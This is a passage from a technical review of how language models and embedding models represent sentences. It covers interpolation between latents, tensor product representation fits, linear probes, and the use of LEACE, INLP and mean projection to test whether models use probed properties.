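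Pathak and colleagues point out that the second version's latents are less than half as spread out as the first's, so the same noise disturbs them more. This makes the second version look much more fragile. Noise of about one standard deviation means $\sigma=1$ for the second version and slightly more than $\sigma=2$ for the first. At that relative noise level, the second version does better, at 0.999 against at most about 0.973. Studies should therefore report noise levels relative to the spread of the vectors.

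Random noise also tends to move a vector very little along the line to any particular other sentence. In a space with 1,024 dimensions, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each dimension moves the vector by about $32\sigma$ in total, but by only about $\sigma$ along that line. A step of the same total length straight towards the other sentence goes about 32 times as far along the line. Meaning can therefore be stable under a lot of noise and still change abruptly on the path between two sentences.

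### Perplexity along a path

Meshchaninov, Shabalin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model*, tested whether intermediate points decode into fluent text. Their system generates text by starting from random latents and gradually removing the noise. It needs a space in which small errors do little damage. They took 100 random pairs of web texts, each 128 tokens long, and decoded 101 evenly spaced points between the two latents. GPT-2 Large then scored each output by its perplexity:

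$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ tokens. Perplexity is low when GPT-2 finds each token easy to predict from the previous ones.

The comparison covered four spaces built on the same frozen encoder. Perplexity at the ends of the path was the same in all four, and in each it peaked in the middle. The space of plain GPT-2 states was the worst, and the space trained jointly with the model that removes the noise was the best. Its peak was about a third as high as in an otherwise identical space without that joint training. This smoothness therefore depends heavily on training.

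Perplexity can be low for bad text, because repetition is easy to predict. When Meshchaninov and colleagues trained their system with too much noise in the decoder's input, the perplexity of newly generated texts fell from 66.3 to 38.1, closer to the 25.7 of real texts. But entropy, which reflects the variety of words within each text, also fell, from 4.25 to 2.19. Perplexity also doesn't measure meaning. A decoder that returned the first text up to the midpoint between them and the second text after it would have low perplexity at every point.

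### Midpoints that recombine phrases

Pathak and colleagues decoded the midpoints of six pairs of texts. In one pair, one text describes a tabby cat with a cup of tea and an open novel, and the other describes a golden retriever with a cup of coffee and an open newspaper. Their midpoint decodes into a fluent sentence about a "golden cat" with coffee and a novel. The decoder combined phrases from both texts instead of averaging the scenes, and it made a binding error by attaching the dog's colour to the cat.

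In another pair, one text says the city should expand bike lanes because safer streets reduce injuries, and the other says it should remove them because narrower roads slow emergency vehicles. The text decoded from the midpoint says that the city should expand the lanes because "safer roads slow emergency injuries", which keeps the first text's conclusion but combines the two reasons into a meaningless one. An intermediate position might be to keep the lanes as they are, or to expand them in some places.

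Less similar texts gave worse results, and the midpoint between a legal memorandum and a fairy tale was barely grammatical. Pathak and colleagues did not expect midpoints to be meaningful averages, and they conclude that midpoints usually are not. The space is robust to noise and many midpoints are readable, but meaning does not change gradually between texts.

The result may not carry over to single-vector embeddings. With 256 vectors per text, different vectors may store different parts of the text, so the decoder could easily take one phrase from each source. A system built for exact reconstruction also has to preserve wording in detail, whereas a dedicated embedding model can discard much of that detail.

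### Curved paths

A poor result on a straight line does not rule out a continuous path. In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) searched for input vectors that make a frozen language model output a chosen text in a single pass. Searches from different random starting points found different vectors for the same text. They found that a slightly curved path between two such vectors can keep producing the text where the straight path fails.

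Interpolating between two of these vectors is an unusually clear test, because the correct output is known at every point. The text should not change at all. On straight lines it did, and the model no longer reconstructed the text accurately. Mezentsev and Oseledets then fitted a curve between each pair of vectors $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^2p_1+2t(1-t)\pi+t^2p_2$$

They adjusted the control point $\pi$ until the model reconstructed the text along the whole curve. The curves were at most 1.2 times as long as the straight lines.

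Vectors for the same text were almost always closer together than vectors for different texts. Nearby vectors tended to have related content, even though moving in a straight line between them failed. Among pairs of equally different texts, vectors were closer when both texts continued the same passage, so distance reflected more than the text itself.

These vectors come from a search, not an encoder, so the finding does not describe sentence embeddings directly, but it shows that a straight line can leave the region of valid vectors when a short detour would stay inside it. A fitted curve needs its own control because it is optimized to produce the desired output. Even in a space with little overall order, a flexible enough curve between two different sentences might pass through convenient intermediate sentences.

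### Averages of SONAR embeddings

SONAR allows a more direct test because it encodes each sentence as a single vector and can decode vectors back into text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* takes two sequences of sentences, one a more intense version of the other, averages the embeddings of matching sentences and decodes the averages. The decoded sentences are coherent and have intermediate meanings.

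Semantic continuity predicts this kind of result, but the examples are favourable. Intensity comes in degrees, so an intermediate sentence exists, and the two versions are otherwise alike. If their cosine were 0.96, as for the two funding notices, the midpoint would have a cosine of 0.99 with both and would stay close to the embeddings of real sentences. A harder test would use a sentence and its negation, since a continuous path between them should pass through some expression of doubt.

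### Interpolating a word inside a sentence

In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) interpolated between words instead of sentences. They replaced one token's input vector with a mixture of the vectors for "apples" and "bananas" and left the rest of the prompt unchanged.

Marro and colleagues asked Llama 3 whether a mixture of "apples" and "bananas" was red, and its answer shifted smoothly from "yes" to "no" as the share of "bananas" grew. When they asked whether the mixture was a fruit, the answer was always "yes". In Llama 3, Mistral and the first version of Gemma, the most common answer for the colour of an intermediate mixture was green, rather than the red of apples or the yellow of bananas. Marro and colleagues take this to mean that the models represent a fruit between the two.

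The model's probabilities have to change continuously when its input does, so the smooth shift is not very surprising. It is more informative that the model treated the mixtures as fruit throughout, since it had never received such inputs in training. The model may answer "green" for a simpler reason than the mixture representing an intermediate fruit. Suppose it gives "red" a probability of 0.5, "green" 0.4 and "yellow" 0.1 for apples, and "yellow" 0.5, "green" 0.4 and "red" 0.1 for bananas. Averaging the two gives 0.3 for red, 0.3 for yellow and 0.4 for green, so green, the second choice for both fruits, becomes the most likely answer.

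Either way, the experiment doesn't test whether meaning changes continuously across sentence embeddings. It varies one word's vector at the input and records the model's answer after the whole network has processed an otherwise normal sentence. A sentence embedding is the result of such processing, and moving through the embedding space can change every word, role and relation at once. A model's answers could change smoothly as the vector for "apples" is blended into the vector for "bananas", even if its sentence embeddings place a claim right next to its negation.

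## Fitting an explicit model of words bound to roles

A tensor product representation (TPR) models the whole sentence embedding, whereas a probe tests for one property and an analogy tests one edit. Given the words of a sentence and the role of each, a single equation should reproduce the embedding. Paul Smolensky proposed TPRs in 1987 as a way for neural networks to represent symbolic structures. Researchers now fit them to networks that weren't designed to use TPRs.

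### Binding by multiplication

Let $f_i$ be the vector of the $i$-th filler, here a word, and $r_i$ the vector of its role. Their outer product $f_i\otimes r_i$ is a matrix that contains every coordinate of $f_i$ multiplied by every coordinate of $r_i$, with a row for each filler coordinate and a column for each role coordinate. The TPR is the sum of these matrices:

$$E=\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i$$

Suppose that cat = (1, 0), dog = (0, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, "The cat chases the dog" becomes

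$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and "The dog chases the cat" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrices differ, whereas the sum of the two word vectors is (1, 1) for both sentences.

Unbinding recovers the filler of a given role. It needs a vector $u_j$ whose dot product is 1 with role $j$ and 0 with every other role, because then

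$$E\,u_j=\sum_i f_i\,(r_i\cdot u_j)=f_j$$

In the example, each role vector is its own unbinding vector. Multiplying the first matrix by (1, 0) gives (1, 0), so the subject is the cat. Multiplying the second by (1, 0) gives (0, 1), so the subject is the dog.

The role vectors must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, but they do not have to be perpendicular. If the object role were (1, 1), the unbinding vectors would be (1, −1) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object. If the object role were (1, 0.1), the unbinding vectors would be (1, −10) and (0, 10), which can magnify any error in $E$ about tenfold.

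If the two role vectors coincide, unbinding is impossible. With (1, 0) for both roles, both sentences become

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

which preserves only the sum of the word vectors. A bag of words is therefore a TPR in which every word has the same role.

An embedding is a vector with a fixed number of coordinates, so researchers flatten $E$ into a list of numbers, $\mathrm{vec}(E)$, and apply a linear map $W$ and a constant $b$:

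$$h=W\,\mathrm{vec}(E)+b$$

The map can rotate and stretch the space, so no single coordinate of $h$ has to correspond to a word or a role. It can also erase role information, as when $W$ adds the two entries in each row and both example sentences become (1, 1) again. So different role vectors in a fitted TPR are not enough to show that the embedding distinguishes the roles.

### How to fit and score a TPR

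The researcher first chooses a role scheme, which is a rule for assigning a role to each word, such as its position from the left or its grammatical function. This turns every sentence into a list of filler–role pairs. Training then adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ to bring the predictions $\hat h_s$ as close as possible to the frozen embeddings $h_s$. One score is the share of variance explained on new sentences, where $\bar h$ is the mean embedding:

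$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_s\|h_s-\hat h_s\|^2}{\sum_s\|h_s-\bar h\|^2}$$

The other score is substitution accuracy. The researcher gives $\hat h_s$ to whatever normally receives $h_s$, such as a decoder, and counts how often the output is still correct.

The two scores don't always match. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* fits a TPR to a recurrent network that reverses lists. The TPR explained only 83% of the variance in the network's internal states, but the decoder still reversed every test list correctly from the TPR's approximations of those states.

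A model can also reach a high $R^2$ without capturing roles at all. Suppose each noun shifts the embedding by one vector as subject and by another as object, and that the two shifts have equal variance across nouns and a correlation of $\rho$. A bag of words has to use the same shift for both roles, but it can still explain $(1+\rho)/2$ of the variance that comes from the nouns, which is 90% for $\rho=0.8$. An $R^2$ is therefore hard to interpret without the $R^2$ of a bag of words on the same sentences.

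### Recurrent networks and early sentence encoders

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, introduced this procedure. They began with networks in which an encoder compresses a list of up to six digits into one vector and a decoder produces an output from it. These are the substitution accuracies for three tasks:

| Task | Position from left | Position from right | Both positions | Bag of words |
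|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the list | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Reverse the list | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Sort the digits | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

A bag of words did almost as well as the other schemes on sorting, where the order of the input is irrelevant, but failed completely on copying and reversing, which depend on order. The networks seem to encode order mainly when their task requires it.

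The linear map and the size of the role vectors both mattered. For the reversing network, a TPR with six-dimensional role vectors reached an accuracy of 0.99 with the map and almost zero without it. Accuracy fell to 0.67 with five dimensions per role and 0.14 with three, even though the filler vectors were longer. A list of six items has six positions, and six role vectors cannot be linearly independent in fewer than six dimensions.

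McCoy and colleagues then fitted TPRs to four sentence encoders. InferSent and SPINN had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Skip-Thought to predict neighbouring sentences, and a tree-shaped network to rate the sentiment of film reviews. The table compares a bag of words with the best of four structured role schemes. The error is relative to the error of a fit to random vectors. The last column shows how often a classifier trained on the real embeddings made the same inference judgement from the approximations:

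| Encoder | Relative error: bag / structured | Same judgement: bag / structured |
|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.71 / 0.77 |
| SPINN | 0.25 / 0.18 | 0.58 / 0.76 |
| Sentiment network | 0.27 / 0.17 | 0.49 / 0.67 |
| Skip-Thought | 0.45 / 0.42 | 0.37 / 0.37 |

A bag of words approximates InferSent fairly well, and structured roles add little. Structured roles help more with the two tree-shaped networks, SPINN and the sentiment network. No scheme approximates Skip-Thought well, with agreement close to chance for three labels. On sentiment, paraphrase and similarity tasks, structured roles have no marked advantage for any encoder. McCoy and colleagues suggest that these embeddings are bags of words with some incomplete structural information, but acknowledge that the encoders may use an untested role scheme.

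The test sentences may also favour the bag of words. In ordinary text, the words usually reveal who did what, so a fit can predict the embedding of "The chef chopped the onion" without representing roles at all. The same study therefore included analogies that hold only under certain role schemes. One example is

$$\text{I see now}-\text{I see}=\text{you know now}-\text{you know}$$

If word positions are numbered from the left, both sides reduce to "now" in third place. If they are numbered from the right, adding "now" changes the roles of all the other words, so the two sides no longer match.

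All four encoders came closest to satisfying the analogies for roles that combine both positions, and were furthest from satisfying those for a bag of words. This is evidence that the encoders are somewhat sensitive to word order, but it is weaker evidence for the combined scheme in particular, because any analogy that holds under that scheme also holds under simpler schemes that merge its roles.

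### Six newer models on one sentence template

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* fits TPRs to sentences of the form "the doctor will help the pilot", with the subject, verb and object as roles. On new sentences, the TPRs explained 94% of the variance in ModernBERT, 92% in EmbeddingGemma and 90% in Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which are dedicated embedding models. They explained less in three language models, with 71% for Qwen3-8B, 64% for OLMo-2-13B and 74% for GPT-OSS-20B. For these models, the sentence vector was the final-layer activation at the full stop. The paper suggests that the fit was weaker partly because this activation was not trained to represent the sentence.

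**Why a TPR predicts constant offsets.** Suppose "lawyer" replaces "doctor" as the subject. The bindings of the verb and the object cancel, as does $b$, and the offset is

$$h'-h=W\,\mathrm{vec}\big((f_{\text{lawyer}}-f_{\text{doctor}})\otimes r_{\text{subject}}\big)$$

This is the same for every verb and object, as an analogy between sentences requires. In the experiment, offsets predicted from the fitted vectors worked at least as well for solving analogies as offsets between real embeddings. In ModernBERT, the predicted offsets had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 with the real ones.

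That cosine is no higher than an average would give. The mean of many vectors with pairwise cosine $c$ has a cosine of $\sqrt{c}$ with each of them. For the real offsets, $c$ is 0.89 and $\sqrt{0.89}=0.94$, so the TPR predicts them about as well as their mean does. Averaging may also explain why the TPR's offsets sometimes solve more analogies than an offset from a single pair.

**Why a TPR predicts linear probes.** If the embedding has this form, a probe for any role can be computed in three steps:

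1. Undo the linear map with an approximate inverse $W^+$, which gives $\mathrm{vec}(E)\approx W^+(h-b)$.
2. Multiply the recovered matrix by the unbinding vector $u_j$ to get the filler of role $j$.
3. Compare the result with every word's filler vector, using a matrix $F$ that has one filler vector per row.

Each step is linear apart from the constant, so together they form a linear probe:

$$\text{scores}=F\,(u_j^\top\otimes I)\,W^+(h-b)$$

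Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The subject and object probes share everything except $u_j$. The next table compares them with ordinary trained probes, in percent correct. The paper labels the last row "Qwen3-8B", but the results appear to be for the embedding model:

| Embedding model | Trained: subject / object | Computed from TPR: subject / object |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 99.3 / 96.5 | 89.6 / 91.5 |
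| EmbeddingGemma | 99.8 / 99.9 | 100.0 / 99.8 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 99.9 / 99.9 | 99.7 / 98.3 |

The paper gives no $R^2$ for a bag-of-words model on these sentences, but the computed probes rule out such a model. If a vector recorded only the two nouns and the verb, a probe could not identify the subject and would be right about half the time.

**Reconstructed patching.** The three language models also had to complete prompts such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the". Ordinary activation patching replaces one activation with the corresponding activation from a prompt about, for example, a linguist, and measures how far the answer shifts from "actor" to "linguist". Reconstructed patching runs the model on only one of the prompts and computes the other activation by replacing "actor" with "linguist" in the subject role, using a TPR fitted to each layer.

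The researchers compared the two methods at every layer and token position. The methods' effects had correlations of at least 0.9998 and differed by at most 0.0014 on average. The correlations are high partly because both methods work only where the activations contain the subject. The small average difference is better evidence that the methods agree, though the average includes positions where neither method has much effect.

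### Subject, first noun or agent?

In every sentence of the template, the subject is also the first noun and the agent. Renaming the subject role "first noun" would change neither the equation nor the fit, so a good fit shows that the embedding distinguishes two noun slots without showing what defines them.

Other constructions separate the labels:

| Sentence | Lawyer's order | Lawyer's grammatical role | Lawyer's thematic role |
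|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer saved the author | first noun | subject | agent |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | second noun | not subject | agent |
| It was the author who the lawyer saved | second noun | subject | agent |

A researcher could fit three TPRs to a mixture of such sentences, each using one of the three definitions of the two noun roles and an extra filler for the construction itself. All three would have the same number of parameters, so the comparison would be fair. Neither of the 2026 TPR studies does this for a dedicated embedding model.

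The other 2026 study, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, does compare word position with syntax in language models. McCoy and colleagues took vectors from seven models at the full stop ending each sentence, using sentences with passives, relative clauses and other variations. They trained a separate decoder to write out each sentence from its vector, then replaced the vectors with TPR approximations. Roles based on word position, counted from both ends of the sentence, did consistently better than roles based on the path through a parse tree. This held even when the decoder had to produce the parse tree.

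For GPT-OSS's middle layer, the decoder reproduced 71% of sentences exactly from the real vectors and 96% from their TPR approximations. The researchers conclude that the real vectors contain a noisy version of the TPR. However, the TPR receives the correct words and positions as input, so it can restore details that the real vectors have lost. The 96% therefore overstates what a decoder can recover from the real vectors.

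### Moving a word to another role

The same study tested whether GPT-OSS relies on this structure when it performs tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and language. It replaced the input tokens' vectors in every layer with TPR approximations, except in the parts of the prompt that never varied. Each approximation had to represent its token and all earlier ones. With roles designed for each task, such as "adjective modifying the object", accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own. Accuracy was lower with word positions as roles, though it came close on the language tasks.

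A TPR also makes it possible to edit a role directly. To move "polite" from the object to the subject in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtract one binding and add another:

$$h'=h-W\,\mathrm{vec}(f_{\text{polite}}\otimes r_{\text{object adj.}})+W\,\mathrm{vec}(f_{\text{polite}}\otimes r_{\text{subject adj.}})$$

They make the corresponding edit in every layer and at every token that should contain information about "polite". If asked to put the sentence in the present tense, GPT-OSS should now answer "The polite economists stop the tourists". These edits worked for 98% of adjectives, 89% of prepositional phrases and 96% of relative clauses. Moving a relative clause sometimes also required its verb to change from singular to plural. Across 31 types of edit, including changes of words, numbers and code, the average success rate was 90%.

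Changing a word usually worked almost as well when the researchers edited only that word's own vectors. Moving a word to another role worked much less well under the same restriction, so information about structure seems to be spread over later tokens.

A further test checked whether the edits worked only by changing word position. Edits that respected sentence structure succeeded almost every time, while most types of edit that matched only the linear order succeeded in at most 7% of cases. Some linear-order edits that moved relative clauses still worked in 38 to 53% of cases, so position probably contributes. All main clauses in the language tasks were active, so the edits separate grammatical structure from word order but not subjects from agents.

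### One vector for every word in every role

On a rival account, the network does not bind words to roles but adds up a separate, unrelated vector for each pair of word and role in the sentence:

$$h=c_{\text{doctor-as-subject}}+c_{\text{help-as-verb}}+c_{\text{pilot-as-object}}+b$$

The fits to the fixed template cannot rule this out. They use 82 words (77 nouns and five verbs), whose filler vectors have at least 128 dimensions, and three roles, whose vectors have four. The vectors in each set can therefore be linearly independent, which makes the products $f\otimes r$ independent too and lets $W$ map each of the 159 possible word-role pairs to any vector. The TPR is then as flexible as a table with a separate entry for each pair, and its $R^2$ measures only how well a sum of separate subject, verb and object contributions fits the embeddings.

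The other results for the template have the same limitation. The rival account also predicts a constant offset, $c_{\text{lawyer-as-subject}}-c_{\text{doctor-as-subject}}$, when "lawyer" replaces "doctor" as subject. Under this account, linear probes also work if the 159 vectors are sufficiently distinct, and adding the offset to an activation reproduces the patch.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* also rewrites the TPR as a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs an activation from a few active features out of a larger set. The autoencoder has one feature for each of the 159 pairs. The version computed from the TPR explained 93% of the variance in ModernBERT's embeddings, compared with 97% for one trained to use the same features.

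A better test is to withhold some word-role pairs from the fit. If "scientist" never occurs as a subject in the training sentences, a table of unrelated vectors cannot predict "scientist as subject", but a systematic code can, because the fit can learn the word from its other uses and the subject role from other words.

The same paper withheld seven nouns from the subject position and seven others from the object position. The TPRs explained 95% of the variance in sentences with a noun in its withheld role, against 97% in other new sentences. But the verb and often the other noun in those sentences were in familiar roles, and the effect of the withheld noun would be partly predictable without binding if it shifts the embedding similarly in both roles. A bag-of-words score on the same sentences would show how much of the variance can be explained without binding.

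McCoy and colleagues use a stricter score, because the decoder or model has to produce an entirely correct output. Suppose a six-item list contains $n$ withheld pairs. Without systematic binding, the best strategy is to put the familiar items in their places and guess the order of the rest, which succeeds with a probability of

$$\frac{1}{n!}$$

The baseline is 1/2 for two withheld pairs and 1/6 for three. In nearly all the networks they tested, including all seven language models, accuracy was well above this baseline when several pairs were unfamiliar. The exceptions were one transformer trained to interleave letters and GPT-OSS on arithmetic. As a control, they applied the method to artificial models whose codes they knew. The method generalised to withheld pairs when the code was systematic and failed when it was not.

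These results make a purely arbitrary table very unlikely, though a network could combine systematic binding with special vectors for some pairs. The tested pairs were new only to the fit, as the networks had encountered those words in those roles. Other research has found that networks often handle new combinations badly, and a network could learn systematic vectors for familiar pairs without having a procedure that extends to new ones.

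### Codes that a linear probe cannot read

Csordás and colleagues reported in 2024 that recurrent networks can store sequences in nonlinear representations. A simple code of this kind marks roles by size. Let the first three coordinates of a vector stand for cats, dogs and cows, and let the subject contribute 1 and the object 0.1:

- Cats chase dogs: (1, 0.1, 0)
- Dogs chase cats: (0.1, 1, 0)

A decoder can read the largest coordinate as the subject, remove it, and read the next largest as the object. A linear probe cannot identify the object reliably for all combinations of the three animals, because the object has the middle value, and a weighted sum can favour large or small values but not middle ones.

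This code is still a TPR, with the single numbers 1 and 0.1 as its role vectors. These differ but are not linearly independent, so unbinding fails. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* argues that TPRs can capture structures like the one Csordás and colleagues describe. In one of its experiments, a linear probe on a gated recurrent network trained to reverse lists identified the first item only 59% of the time, but the decoder produced the correct reversal from a TPR approximation in 99.96% of cases. Probe accuracy can therefore underestimate how well a network encodes order.

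A good fit also does not show that the network computes outer products. In the 2018 study, McCoy and colleagues replaced the outer product with a coordinate-by-coordinate product of filler and role. With vectors of 60 numbers, this version approximated the reversing network as well as the outer product did. In their 2026 study, they note that all the major schemes for binding vectors are special cases of a TPR followed by a linear map, so a successful fit supports the whole family rather than any one scheme.

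A TPR with separate roles for subject, verb and object excludes interactions between them, such as a subject's contribution changing with the verb. Interactions could account for some of the 26 to 36% of variance that remains unexplained in the language models on the fixed template. One could check this by averaging the TPR's errors over the training sentences for each combination of subject and verb, then adding that average to the predictions for new sentences with the same combination. With about 60 training sentences per combination, random errors would largely cancel, and any improvement in the predictions would indicate an interaction that the sum of bindings does not capture.

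## Judging whether the model uses what a probe finds

When McCoy and colleagues moved "polite" to another role inside GPT-OSS, the model's answer changed to match. This change is evidence that the model uses the role information, which a probe alone can't show.

*Before the Choice* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Ravichander and colleagues that probes can be highly accurate for properties irrelevant to the model's task. A property may also matter most at a different layer from the one where it is easiest to decode. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time. Word prediction worsened most when they removed it from layer 11, although linear probes decoded parts of speech best from earlier layers.

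A test of use has four steps:

1. Choose the output that counts as use, such as the next word, a classifier's label or a similarity ranking.
2. Edit the property in the vector, either by removing it or by changing its value.
3. Make control edits of equal size in random directions and in directions that represent irrelevant properties.
4. Check that the edit left other properties alone.

"Equal size" can mean an equal number of dimensions or an equal distance moved. Removing one random direction from a 768-dimensional vector reduces its squared length by about 1/768 on average. Removing a direction that separates two languages may reduce it by much more, so a control matched only on the number of dimensions can change the vectors far too little. It is safer to match the distance moved as well.

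### When the output is a similarity ranking

For a dedicated embedding model, the natural output is the similarity ranking, and the test is whether a sentence's neighbours change as predicted. The ranking is a known formula, so the contribution of any direction can be calculated. If $w$ is a direction of length 1, and $x_\perp$ and $y_\perp$ are what remains of $x$ and $y$ without it, then

$$x\cdot y=(x\cdot w)(y\cdot w)+x_\perp\cdot y_\perp$$

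Almost every direction therefore affects the similarities a little, but a direction matters only if removing it changes the order of the neighbours. In the earlier three-coordinate example, where the third coordinate encodes the agent, "The lawyer saved the author" has a cosine of 0.98 with its role reversal and 0.84 with its passive. Deleting that coordinate changes these to 1 and 0.83. The reversal is still the nearer neighbour, so role does not affect this ranking.

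A stricter test of roles compares the sentence's embedding $h$ with two passives that contain the same words. Let $s$ be the embedding of "The author was saved by the lawyer", which keeps the roles, and $r$ that of "The lawyer was saved by the author", which reverses them. The margin is

$$m=\cos(h,s)-\cos(h,r)$$

An edit of $h$ that swaps agent and patient should lower $m$, ideally from positive to negative, while control edits should not. After the swap, the embedding should still be closer to past-tense neighbours than to present-tense ones. The researcher has to fit the edit on sentences with other nouns, verbs and constructions, because moving $h$ towards $r$ and away from $s$ would lower $m$ in any embedding space, even one with no general direction for roles.

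Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, ran a test of this kind on ten embedding models, although their aim was to improve search. They took summaries of Swiss court cases in German, French and Italian and searched for each summary's counterpart in another language. They then removed language information from the embeddings with LEACE, a method explained below, and searched again. These are the shares of searches in which the counterpart came first:

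| Embedding model | German–Italian: before / after | German–French: before / after | French–Italian: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.003 / 0.023 | 0.008 / 0.030 | 0.040 / 0.260 |
| Multilingual E5-base | 0.124 / 0.749 | 0.178 / 0.748 | 0.821 / 0.979 |
| Multilingual E5-large | 0.175 / 0.826 | 0.300 / 0.852 | 0.831 / 0.983 |
| Nomic-v2 | 0.600 / 0.765 | 0.596 / 0.767 | 0.968 / 0.979 |

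Language affected the E5 models' rankings so much that, in German–Italian and German–French searches, a text in the query's language usually ranked above the matching text. The main comparison has no random-direction control, but removing random directions would be unlikely to improve the search so much. Fan and colleagues also checked for side effects by fitting the removal on one collection and applying it to unrelated benchmarks, where the two models they tested scored no lower than before.

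The gains were larger where a single direction accounted for more of the variation in the embeddings (r = 0.79). That fits the formula above, since a direction with large values contributes more to every similarity. Tense or agency may contribute much less than language does, so removing them could leave most rankings unchanged.

### Removing a property

In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, the researcher removes a property from an internal vector and lets the model finish its computation. If performance falls more than it does after control edits, the model relied on something the removal destroyed.

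The simplest removal uses the weight vector $w$ of a linear probe. It subtracts the part of the vector $h$ that lies along $w$:

$$\tilde h=h-\frac{h\cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

For $h=(2,1)$ and $w=(1,1)$, the result is $(0.5,-0.5)$. Its dot product with $w$ is 0, so this probe now gives every sentence the same score.

Another probe may still succeed after the information used by the first is removed. Suppose the average past-tense and present-tense embeddings differ by (1, 1), but the first probe uses only the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves a difference in the second. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore trains a new probe after each removal and continues until probes fail. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) used INLP to study how language models use grammatical number, and found the relevant information in different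 layers for nouns and verbs.

INLP can remove far too much. Mean projection needs no trained probe and removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average vector and the average of the rest. LEACE starts from a theorem that Belrose and colleagues proved. No linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average vector. Among the linear edits that achieve this, LEACE moves the vectors the least. For two classes, its formula reduces to

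$$\tilde h=h-\frac{d^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{d^\top\Sigma^{-1}d}\,d$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two class averages, $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. Every vector moves only along $d$. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions and INLP removed 360.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compares the three methods on BERT. It removes information about grammatical relations (41 classes), fine parts of speech (45) or coarse parts of speech (12), then measures how often BERT predicts the right word. Before any removal, BERT was right 94.1% of the time, because this version of the test does not hide the word in the input. The control removes the same number of random directions.

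| Method | Relations: removed / control | Fine parts of speech: removed / control | Coarse parts of speech: removed / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

INLP lowered accuracy more than mean projection or LEACE did, but its result is much weaker evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. It made 779 projections in a model whose standard version has 768 coordinates, and random projections lowered accuracy even more. The controls for mean projection and LEACE barely affected accuracy. Mean projection's effect was also specific. When it removed coarse parts of speech, accuracy fell by 68 points on determiners such as "the" but did not fall on verbs.

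Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the edited model to see whether its accuracy recovered. After mean projection or LEACE, accuracy rose to about 97%, above the original 94.1%. The labels must therefore have done more than replace the information the edit removed, so the recovery is weaker evidence than the comparison with random directions.

Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from every layer of larger language models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older removal method raised the loss to 3.24. They point out that if they had used only the older method, they would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

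A lack of damage is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may have a second copy of the information or another way to compute the answer. The removal may also be incomplete, because LEACE only guarantees that linear classifiers fail. If a coordinate is 1 or −1 equally often for one class and always 0 for the other, both classes average 0, but a nonlinear layer can still tell them apart.

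### Changing a property to another value

A counterfactual edit gives the property a different value instead of removing it. With a single probe direction and a threshold at zero, a method called AlterRep first computes $\tilde h$ as above and then places the vector on the opposite side:

$$h'=\tilde h-\alpha\,\frac{h\cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

With $\alpha=1$, the vector (2, 1) from the earlier example becomes (−1, −2), and its dot product with $w$ changes from 3 to −3. Gradient-based methods instead make many small changes to a vector until a nonlinear probe predicts the new value. Activation patching needs no probe, because it copies activations from another sentence.

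Editing has an advantage over removal because it should change the model's output in a specific way. If an edit changes the subject of "the boy with the keys … the door" from singular to plural, BERT should choose "lock" over "locks". General damage might make the model choose badly, but it would not reliably make it choose the form expected from the edit.

### Scoring the edit itself

An edit that has no effect on the output may have failed to change the property. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) proposed first checking the edited vectors with validation probes, trained on different sentences from those used to design the edit.

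Completeness measures how fully the edit changed the target property. For a change from singular to plural, it is the probability the validation probe assigns to "plural" after the edit. For a removal, it is 1 if the probe assigns both values a probability of 0.5, and 0 if it assigns either value a probability of 1.

Intervention selectivity measures how far the edit left another property alone. If $p$ and $\tilde p$ are a validation probe's probabilities for that property before and after the edit,

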